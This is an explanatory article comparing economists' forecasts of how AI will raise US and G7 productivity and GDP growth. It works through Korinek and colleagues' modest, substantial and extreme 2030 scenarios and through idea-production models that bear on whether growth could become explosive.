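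They then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which account for 7 percent of employment. Another 63 percent of workers would use AI for part of their job and become more productive. The forecast adds the labour costs saved, the higher productivity of the workers who stay, and the output of replaced workers in their new jobs, which the economists assumed would be slightly less productive. The result is about 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years, which would double the recent rate.

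The boost for workers who stay matters most to the forecast, which would still be 1.2 points a year if no jobs were lost. Hatzius and colleagues based this boost on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, in which productivity per worker typically grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. They admit that extrapolating from older AI is hard. Firms that adopt a new technology early may also be better run to begin with, so these studies are weaker evidence than the experiments Acemoglu uses.

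The gain also depends heavily on the difficulty cutoff. If AI can only do tasks like skimming a short article for its main point, at difficulty 2, the gain falls to 0.3 points a year. If it can do the hospital analysis, the gain rises to 2.9 points. AI in 2026 can do much harder work than the baseline assumes, which favours the higher scenarios, but only if firms adopt it as widely as the economists assumed.

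### The OECD's estimates

In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) predicted that AI would raise annual US TFP growth by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points over ten years. They work at the OECD, but the views are their own. They apply a version of Acemoglu's method to each sector separately, because sectors such as finance and farming will gain very different amounts.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain their method in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an update covering the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. They use a saving of 30 percent per task, the average from the three most precise studies. Unlike Acemoglu, they don't multiply this saving by the labour share, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and office space. That makes their gain about twice as large as his for the same amount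 of exposed work. Their larger estimate is right only if firms put the freed equipment to other uses or stop paying for it.

They estimate that AI could speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, and about 10 to 30 percent in sectors such as farming and construction. AI could spread as slowly as electricity did, as fast as computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. In these scenarios, 30 to 60 percent of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI in their core business by 2034. At the top of these ranges, productivity would rise by about 14 percent over ten years in finance (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3) and by at most 5 percent in the least exposed sectors. The calculation counts every firm that adopts AI as using it for all the tasks it could speed up, so the result will be too high if most firms use it for only some of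 them.

Combining the sectors' productivity gains into a figure for the whole economy requires another model. Cheaper legal or financial services lower costs for the firms that buy them, which increases the total gain. But sectors with small gains may become a larger share of the economy and lower the average gain.

The estimates have risen. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to TFP growth in the United States. A revised version of the 2024 paper gives 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract reproduced in *奇跡か伝説か* (himaginary, 2025), a post on a Japanese economics blog. For labour productivity in the United States and Britain, the G7 update gives 0.4 to 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 for the United States in 2024. The top figure assumes that AI spreads as fast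 as mobile phones did. Italy and Japan gain only 0.2 to 0.8 points, because they have smaller knowledge-intensive sectors and the economists expect slower adoption there. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, covers how trade spreads the gains between countries.

### Why the annual figures don't match

All these forecasts predict a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which the forecasters divide by the number of years they expect the gain to take. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence*, for example, forecasts that labour productivity will be about 15 percent higher once firms have fully adopted AI. In the original report, spreading the gain over 20 years cut the annual boost to about half, and spreading it over 30 years cut it to a third. Neither changed the eventual level of productivity.

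The yearly average also doesn't show when the gains arrive. Arnon projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which averages 0.15 percentage points a year, but he expects almost none of it at the start. Goldman Sachs' ten-year period begins only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, while Aghion and Bunel's began in 2024.

Forecasters also differ in whether they measure TFP or labour productivity, which rises by more because of capital deepening. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by the OECD economists, converts TFP growth into labour productivity growth with a standard multiplier of 1.5. This is the same as dividing by labour's share of income, as Acemoglu does for GDP, with a share of two-thirds. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP growth then become about 1.0 point of labour productivity growth, which is within the range they got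 from history. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points are about one and a half times that, though they are more than twice the unconverted figure.

GDP includes spending on AI itself, so building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody uses it productively. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to add as much as 0.6 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2027 while productivity gains remain limited, according to Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*.

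*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists many of the main forecasts in a single column, which shows how easily these measures get mixed up. For economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, it gives 2.5 percent a year, far above Aghion and Bunel. But those economists assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and a 2023 paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher after ten years. Because they didn't estimate AI's effect on productivity themselves, their figure is not independent support for the 1.5 points.

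The table converts TFP forecasts to labour productivity by multiplying them by 1.5. A dash means the forecast has no directly comparable input. The table includes a forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress. Third Way, a US think tank, reports that the CBO expects increased AI investment and use to raise TFP growth by 0.1 points a year over the next decade.

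| Forecast | Measure | Horizon | Published gain, points a year | As labour productivity | Exposed share | Adoption share | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | Ten years | 0.07 | 0.1 | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost |
| CBO, from Third Way | US TFP | 2026–36 | 0.1 | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| Arnon | US TFP | To 2035 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 40% | 23%, then rising | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% |
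| *Miracle or Myth* | US TFP | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 | Varies by sector | Varies by scenario | 30% of total cost |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 update | US and UK labour productivity | To 2034 | 0.4–1.3 | 0.4–1.3 | About 10–80%, by sector | 30–60% of firms | 30% of total cost |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | Ten years from 2024 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost |
| Hatzius and colleagues, Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | Ten years after about half of firms adopt | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | – | – |

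Arnon's converted figure is probably higher than he would accept, because his GDP gain is the same size as his TFP gain and so includes no contribution from extra capital. Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, at 0.51 points of TFP growth a year, falls within the OECD economists' 2024 range.

### Who revised their forecast, and who benefits

Aghion and Bunel repeat their numbers unchanged in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*. Arnon plans to update his numbers as more data come in. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Goldman Sachs still uses its main assumption, that AI could automate tasks that take up about a quarter of US work hours.

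But Goldman Sachs has never simply added the 1.5 points to its growth forecasts. In the 2023 report, its economists said the estimate was too uncertain to include. That October, they included a much smaller effect, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) reports as 0.1 points of US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034. Goldman Sachs gives two reasons for the difference. Its forecasts already assumed continued progress in technology, so adding all of AI's effect would count some of it twice, and underlying productivity growth has tended to slow over time, so AI's gains would partly offset that slowdown. The economists also expected adoption to take a long time.

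Banks and consultancies have an interest in these forecasts. Goldman Sachs earns money from trading and investment banking, which benefit from enthusiasm about a new technology, and it pays its analysts partly out of the firm's profits, according to the disclosures in its 2023 report. In 2023 McKinsey, which helps companies adopt AI, estimated 0.1 to 0.6 points a year, according to Cunningham. That is below Aghion and Bunel's figure, so the interest doesn't always lead to a higher number. Readers can check the difficulty cutoff and the firm studies behind Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points, and these are a better basis for judging the estimate than the bank's interest is.

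## The case for transformative growth by 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030, compared with 2 percent without AI. That would be faster than rich economies have grown before, unlike the growth in any of the forecasts so far.

Korinek and his coauthors wrote three scenarios, modest, substantial and extreme, so that people who disagree about AI can see what their beliefs imply for the economy. They are not predicting the extreme scenario, but it is useful because it shows what would have to happen for growth to reach 15 percent. Korinek heads Anthropic's economic research on transformative AI, according to KMUW's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

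### The five inputs

Five inputs define a scenario. The exposed share, the adoption share and the saving per task are in the formula. The fourth is the automation share, which is the fraction of AI's work that AI does without a worker. The fifth is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over. The last two have little effect on TFP, but they determine how much income moves from workers to the owners of capital.

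| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Adoption share | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Saving per task (logarithm) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | As in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | As in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The starting values come from data on AI use. The exposed share of 14 percent comes from a study of which work tasks people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for. For adoption, Korinek and colleagues start with a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They lower that to 10 percent because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. Multiplying the two shares implies that AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026.

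The 2030 values are assumptions, some better supported than others. The exposed shares range from the low end to near the high end of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Evidence from field trials and leading firms suggests a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 today. The extreme scenario's 0.80 is half the 1.6 that another Anthropic study estimated from conversations with Claude. About half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use by companies that build Claude into their own software. New tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987 and grew at about half its pace from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which has no precedent in those figures.

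### The extreme scenario, step by step

In Korinek and colleagues' scenario, AI can do or speed up half of the economy's tasks by January 2030, and people use it for 60 percent of that work, or 30 percent of all work (0.5 × 0.6). The scenario confines AI to cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of US workers, so people in those jobs use AI for almost half of their work (0.30 / 0.624 = 0.48).

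A logarithmic saving of 0.80 means that a task costs 55 percent less than before, or that the same money buys 2.2 times as much of it. Including labour's 60 percent share of income, the formula gives:

TFP gain ≈ 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144

The exact solution is 0.126 in logs, or 13.4 percent, which allows for the shrinking share of spending that goes to work AI makes cheaper. Less than half a percentage point of the 13.4 percent comes from faster discovery of new ideas.

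Aghion and Bunel's inputs also imply that AI does 30 percent of the work (0.60 × 0.50). Their gain is half as large because they assume a smaller saving, and they assume it takes ten years. The extreme scenario is therefore much more unusual in the size and speed of its saving than in the share of work AI does.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the exposed and adoption shares follow S-shaped curves, and they publish enough detail to calculate the values for the years in between. This table shows those values for the extreme scenario.

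| Date | Exposed share, percent | Adoption share, percent | Share of all work done with AI, percent | Saving per task (logarithm) | TFP gain from the formula, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| January 2027 | 19 | 14 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| January 2028 | 29 | 25 | 7.5 | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| January 2029 | 41 | 42 | 17 | 0.70 | 7.1 |
| January 2030 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0.80 | 14.4 |

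Half of the TFP gain arrives in 2029. The 15.4 percent growth rate is therefore for a single year, when growth is fastest. Growth could not stay that high in this model, because AI would eventually run out of cognitive work to take over. The MIT Stone Center's figure of 2.10 points a year spreads the gain over six years from 2024, which makes the change look more gradual than it is. Counting from mid-2026, the extreme scenario adds about 3.5 points a year.

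The timetable also shows when data could start to rule out scenarios. In January 2027, AI does between 1.6 and 2.6 percent of all work in the three scenarios, a difference that surveys could hardly detect. A year later, it does 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one.

### Why GDP rises far more than TFP

| In January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
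|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, percent above no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| GDP, percent above no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the past year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Capital stock, percent above no-AI path | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Labour's share of income, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Even the substantial scenario is a boom by recent standards. Its GDP growth reaches 5.4 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of US growth during the dot-com boom.

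In every scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP. When AI takes over a task completely, the money that paid a worker's wages goes to the owners of the computers instead, however small the saving. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work alone, so it takes over 27 percent of the tasks people used to do (0.9 × 0.30). The wages for those tasks made up 16.2 percent of national income (0.27 × 0.60). AI does the work for 55 percent less, and demand for that work grows by only about half, so spending on it falls by a third, to 10.9 percent of income. All of this goes to capital, raising its share of income from 40 to 50.9 percent.

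To earn that income, investors build more computers and whatever else AI needs. By January 2030 the capital stock is 56.3 percent larger than it would have been. Firms still want more capital than investors supply, so the price of renting it rises by 16 percent, and capital's share of income reaches 54.8 percent.

The contributions to GDP can be added up as logarithms:

- TFP adds 0.126.
- The larger capital stock adds about 0.21, which is its growth of 0.447 multiplied by capital's share of income, averaging about 47 percent over the period.
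- Higher unemployment takes away about 0.05.

The total is 0.29, close to the exact value of 0.28, which corresponds to GDP being 32.4 percent higher. So in the extreme scenario, extra capital adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does.

Total labour income ends up about where it would have been without AI, because labour's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but wages fall 11.5 percent in cognitive jobs and rise 33.6 percent in all others. Almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician and because wages in cognitive jobs take time to fall. If those wages adjusted at once, far fewer people would lose their jobs and GDP would rise 36.6 percent, but cognitive wages would fall 42 percent.

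### How much capital could investors add?

The GDP gain depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which measures how much more capital investors provide when it earns more. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, so if the rental price of capital is 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, the capital stock is about 3 percent larger. They halved other economists' long-run estimate of about 6 because it describes an adjustment that takes decades. Even 3 implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates could fund, as they acknowledge, but they chose a high value because AI runs mostly on computers, which companies finance in a world market and can build in a year or two.

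The table shows the extreme scenario with other values. The row for extra capital uses the model's assumption that the capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 times annual GDP.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above no-AI path | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Capital stock, percent above no-AI path | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Extra capital, in years of no-AI GDP | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
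| Return on capital after wear and tear, percent | 10.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average wage, percent above no-AI path | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |

With an elasticity of 1, GDP rises a third less, and the average wage falls instead of rising. Workers lose tasks to machines in either case, but they gain less when machines are scarce and expensive.

The extra capital is a serious problem for the extreme scenario. Investors would have to add capital worth two years of GDP in three and a half years. That is more than half of GDP every year, on top of the about 24 percent that the model's economy normally needs to replace worn-out capital and grow by 2 percent. Americans could hardly save that much, so most of the money would have to come from abroad. With an elasticity of 1, the extra investment would still be about a third of GDP a year.

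These numbers may overstate how much capital AI needs, because Korinek and colleagues treat all capital as one good, although houses last for decades and computers for a few years. A company has to earn back the price of a computer quickly, so each dollar spent on one should produce more income a year than a dollar spent on a building. However, companies would also have to replace the computers sooner.

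Korinek and colleagues also point out that their model doesn't connect the return on capital to how fast the economy is growing, and that doing so could raise the return substantially. People who expect to be much richer in five years have less reason to save now, so investors would probably demand a much higher return than 8.3 percent. A shortage of capital would also threaten the TFP gain, because AI could not do 30 percent of the work without enough computers. But the 32 percent rise in GDP depends on capital the most, and it is the hardest of the headline results to believe.

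### Workers that firms can build

A broader argument for transformative growth doesn't depend on these numbers. Capital deepening normally can't sustain growth, because an economy can't add workers as fast as it adds machines. But firms can build as many AI workers as they have money and materials for. If AI and robots could do everything people do, a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth, and doubling the number of machines would double output.

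In a simple economy where machines do all the work, growth would be:

growth rate = share of GDP invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

With Korinek and colleagues' figures for the economy without AI, this comes to 0.24 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2 percent a year, the same as now. If each dollar of capital produced 80 cents of output a year instead of 29, growth would be 14 percent (0.24 × 0.80 − 0.05) and would not fade. So being able to build workers lets growth continue, but growth is fast only if AI and robots produce a lot for what they cost.

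Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition to such an economy. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that keeps rising. If there are always enough tasks above that level, people never run out of work, and wages may rise forever. If human tasks only go up to a certain complexity, machines eventually do all of them, and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation moves faster than investors can add capital, because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks.

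According to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the scenarios include one where AI automates tasks as gradually as in past decades, and others where transformative AI arrives in 20 years or in 5. Both dates are assumptions, and the five-year one follows one of the shorter estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), another summary of the scenarios, explains that the level of complexity machines can handle grows at a rate set in advance, based on trends in computing power and AI capabilities. In one of the slower scenarios, output grows by about 2 percent a year.

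The paper was published in March 2024, so its five-year case would have to happen by 2029. That looks very unlikely, because AI was doing about 1.4 percent of US work in mid-2026 by Korinek and colleagues' own estimate. However, that figure measures how much people use AI, not what it could do. The extreme scenario assumes much less, with AI doing 30 percent of tasks by 2030 and no physical tasks.

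Land, raw materials and perhaps energy could also slow growth, because companies can't make more of them the way they can make more computers. Korinek and Suh find that such shortages could worsen the fall in wages.

### How plausible is the extreme scenario?

One objection is that the extreme scenario sets every input high at once. Lowering just one of them to its value in the substantial scenario makes the TFP gain much smaller. The gain falls from 14.4 percent to 8.6 percent with an exposed share of 0.3, to 9.6 percent with an adoption share of 0.4, or to 8.1 percent with a saving of 0.45. If the three inputs were independent, they would be very unlikely to all turn out this high.

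The range of work AI can do, the savings on each task and the speed of adoption probably aren't independent. AI that can do more kinds of work reliably should also save more on each task, and firms have more reason to adopt it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that goes with the paper, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself, along with fast adoption. These links make the combination more likely than the separate numbers suggest, but they also make almost everything depend on one big assumption. Better AI also doesn't guarantee adoption at this speed, which would be far faster than for most earlier technologies.

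Anthropic's own leaders don't seem to expect growth this fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads the company's institute, told NPR in September 2026 that AI would get "really, really good" but would spread through the economy more slowly than people think, in a report that KMUW carried. In October he told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, while the other two scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion. He said that reaching $44 trillion depended on AI spreading through the economy "in the coming year", and admitted that it sounded far-fetched. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when people take such a number seriously, even if nobody at the company calls it a forecast.

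The possibility also worries people outside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter calling for research and safeguards before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu signed it despite his low forecast.

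Korinek and colleagues agree with the complaint that they assumed their 2030 values. They wanted a common way to state disagreements, in numbers that researchers can measure as the years go by. That is a fair answer for a tool, but it means the paper gives no reason to think the extreme scenario is likely. According to Anthropic, some economists who read an early draft thought this scenario was better seen as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects that already show up in the data.

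Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the model to compare the scenarios with public opinion. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. About 10 percent of people gave answers consistent with the extreme scenario. The survey is weak evidence about what AI will do, and the answers depended heavily on the question. Workers in cognitive jobs typically expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 27 percent of their hours by 2030, but their answers about a list of eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using 27 percent would put the exposed share at about 0.17, lower than in even the modest scenario.

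Another objection is that economists build growth models to explain ordinary growth, and simplifications that do little harm at 2 percent a year may matter a great deal at 15. A sceptic makes this point in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth. The elasticity of capital supply is one example, since economists can't learn from past booms how investors would respond to one this large. Other models also produce very fast growth, but they rely on similar simplifications. In one from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

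Korinek and colleagues' model also leaves out things that could make the gains smaller or larger. For example, it doesn't account for unemployed people spending less, which would reduce demand for what firms produce. With unemployment at 11.9 percent, that could make the GDP gain a good deal smaller, at least for a while.

Leaving out robots, by contrast, lowers the growth estimate. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects none of the physical work in the economy, and they stop at 2030 largely because they can't defend that assumption beyond then. Better robots would allow AI to take over more work, so jobs such as construction and nursing would hold the economy back less. More than one reviewer of the draft also thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

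## The case that AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas

Some cognitive workers are scientists and engineers, whose ideas later make everyone else more productive. In a 2023 Brookings Institution paper, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek argued that AI would therefore raise the growth rate of productivity as well as its level. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and AI lets researchers get 20 percent more done, then by their argument growth rises to 2.4 percent and stays there, whereas cheaper bookkeeping raises output only once.

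Korinek has since co-written two papers with very different results. In one, Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which faster discovery adds very little by 2030. The other, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates an economy in which AI research leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about the ideas production function. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, gives the same explanation for why economists disagree about AI and science.

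### What the equation contains

In its simple form, the ideas production function gives the number of new ideas a year. Dividing by the existing stock of ideas turns it into a growth rate, and the full version has one more exponent:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

A is the stock of ideas, and R is research effort, which economists measure by the number of researchers or by spending. The constant ν (nu) sets the scale and cancels out when they compare an economy with AI to the same economy without it.

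The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster people discover ideas when more of them do research at the same time. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If it is below one, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's argument holds if the exponent φ is one, but not if φ is below one, because a single increase in research effort then raises growth only temporarily as a result of fishing out.

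### How much harder ideas are getting to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured ideas by the resulting TFP growth, and research effort by the number of researchers that spending on research and development could hire at the wage of skilled workers. In the United States, they found that research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, halved about every 13 years. That result is central to *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), in which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticizes the more dramatic forecasts.

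Their estimate of fishing out is 1 − φ = 3.1. It means that for each 1 percent TFP has grown, research effort must be 3.1 percent higher to keep growth at the same rate. Growth of 1 percent a year therefore takes 3.1 percent more research every year, which is about how fast US research effort has grown since the Second World War. (If TFP grew by 1.7 percent a year, effort would have to double every 13 years.)

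Korinek and colleagues convert 3.1 to 2.86 because they measure research by the goods it uses up and ideas by how much they raise labour productivity. If research effort rises permanently by some factor, the stock of ideas ends up higher by that factor raised to the power λ/(1 − φ), once fishing out has cancelled the boost to growth. Korinek and colleagues assume no duplication, so this power, the long-run response, is 1/2.86, or about 0.35. Doubling research effort therefore yields the eventual gain of 27 percent (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27), and a tenfold increase raises the stock of ideas by 124 percent.

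The table uses their equations to show how long this takes if the whole increase in effort happens at once. Each figure is the percentage by which the stock of ideas exceeds what it would otherwise have been.

| Years after the increase | Effort doubles | Effort rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 45 |
| 10 | 12 | 68 |
| 25 | 20 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 117 |
| In the end | 27 | 124 |

Both columns show level effects, but growth would be faster for a long time as those effects built up. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a gain in ideas raises TFP by about 60 percent as much. Over the first ten years, doubling research effort would add about 0.7 points a year to TFP growth, and a tenfold increase would add about 3 points, roughly three times what the computer boom added. So even if new ideas become much harder to find, AI could make growth much faster for a decade or more if it multiplied research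 effort enough.

The timing is much less certain than the final gain. Historical growth rates determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), and many pairs of values give the same ratio. If λ were 0.5, with φ adjusted to fit the same history, the final gains would be identical but would take about twice as long to arrive. After ten years, a tenfold increase in effort would have raised the stock of ideas by 30 percent instead of 68 percent. Historical data can't provide separate measurements of λ and φ, because research effort has risen gradually and never jumped tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper about AI that helps build better AI, lists this measurement as work still to do.

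Because of fishing out, AI could also help research a great deal without making growth faster than it is now. In Korinek and colleagues' model without AI, research spending has to grow by 4.8 percent a year to keep TFP growing at 1 percent, while GDP grows by only 2 percent. Research's share of GDP therefore rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, and at that pace it would reach 14 percent in the 2070s. Growth will slow if countries are unwilling to spend that much and research doesn't get cheaper. AI's first benefit might be to prevent that slowdown.

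### Why discovery adds so little in the extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues use this equation in all three of their scenarios. By January 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.07, 0.20 and 0.61 percent larger than it would be without AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is growing by 2.02 percent a year by then, compared with 1.67 percent without AI.

One reason is that research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research effort in the extreme scenario ends up only 32 percent higher. If effort stayed at that level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger. But most of the rise in GDP comes in the last two years, so by 2030 researchers have had little time to find new ideas.

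Their model also assumes that a research budget buys the same mix of goods and work as the rest of the economy, including physical work that AI doesn't speed up. This probably understates what AI would do for research, because a university physics department, for example, should have more use for AI than a building site.

If AI had doubled research effort overnight in mid-2026, their equations imply that TFP would be about 3 percent higher by January 2030, as much as in the entire substantial scenario. A tenfold jump would make it about 20 percent higher, compared with 13.4 percent in the extreme scenario. An overnight jump is unrealistic, but the comparison shows that the small result depends on the assumption about research budgets as well as on fishing out.

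Korinek and colleagues call the effect a lower bound because new ideas never improve AI in their model. If AI research leads to better AI, the benefit appears only in the saving per task, which they set in advance for each scenario. Adding the effects of rapid self-improvement to the extreme scenario could therefore count some of them twice, because its saving of 0.80 may already include them.

### The condition for explosive growth

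Research effort has grown slowly in the past because it depends on people. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, argues in Asterisk's debate that before modern times, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke in the 20th century, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because extra output could pay for more AI systems to do research.

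Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when such a loop makes growth accelerate. They assume that AI can do all the work, in production and in research, so that output depends only on ideas and machines:

output = A × K^β

K is the stock of machines, and β (beta) measures how much output responds to having more of them. If β is one, twice as many machines produce twice as much.

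Suppose the economy doubles both the machines that make things and the machines that do research. The first doubling multiplies output by 2^β. The second eventually multiplies the stock of ideas, and therefore output, by 2 raised to the long-run response, λ/(1 − φ). Multiplying the two effects adds the exponents, so output more than doubles if:

λ/(1 − φ) + β > 1

When the sum is greater than one, the economy can pay for each doubling of its machines more easily than the last, so each doubling takes less time. If the sum is exactly one, growth is steady, and if it is less than one, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

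Erdil and Besiroglu set the long-run response at 0.32, which is 1 divided by Bloom and colleagues' 3.1. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68, so it can accelerate even if machines run into quite strong diminishing returns. With β at one, each doubling takes about 20 percent less time than the last. If the first took ten years, the second would take eight and the third a little over six, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 years.

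This also explains why growth doesn't accelerate today. People still do most of the work, so β is roughly capital's share of income, or 0.4, and adding 0.32 gives 0.72, well below one. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital's share reaches only about 0.55, which brings the sum to 0.87. By this rough test, an economy could grow by 15 percent for a year without having started to explode.

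Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth of at least 30 percent a year in world output, and they show that AI could reach that rate without any new ideas. They estimate that a computer able to do as many calculations as a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI could do an average worker's job on such a computer, and countries invested about 20 percent of their output, the number of AI workers would grow fast enough. Delays of a few years in building machines lower the growth rate only slightly. But the brain estimate doesn't establish whether software can do a worker's job with no more calculations than a brain uses.

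They put the odds at about even that widespread automation will happen this century and lead to explosive growth. Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the paper.

### Models in which people still do part of the research

In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones ask what happens while machines can do only some of the research. Matt Clancy, the economist who argues against Besiroglu in Asterisk, gives a simple version of their model. Inventing enough to raise incomes by 2 percent a year requires a great many tasks, from developing theories to working out how to manufacture a product, and inventors can't skip any of them. As ideas get harder to find, each task takes 1 percent more hours every year.

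Now suppose machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1 percent more labour. That is just enough to cover the extra hours, so growth stays at 2 percent even though machines do more of the research every year. Clancy thinks this is a good description of the 20th century.

If machines took over half of the tasks at once, there would be twice as many people for each remaining task, and invention would go twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, machines would have to do 90 percent of the tasks. In this model, growth keeps accelerating only if machines take over tasks ever faster, or if they take over all of them. Once machines do every task, no human task holds research back, and Erdil and Besiroglu's condition applies. In a 2026 paper, Jones and Tonetti explore how long hard-to-improve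 tasks could slow growth.

Davidson and colleagues look for a route to explosive growth that doesn't require machines to do everything. Software research is a promising candidate because better AI software lets the same computers do more research. If those computers did all the software research, research effort would rise in proportion to the quality of the software. Progress would then accelerate if a 1% increase in research effort eventually improved software by more than 1%. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy implies an improvement of only 0.32%, so software would have to respond to research much more strongly than the economy as a whole to accelerate by itself.

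Davidson and colleagues model research as a set of sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better software, for example, can speed up progress elsewhere, which in turn speeds up software. They call this the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

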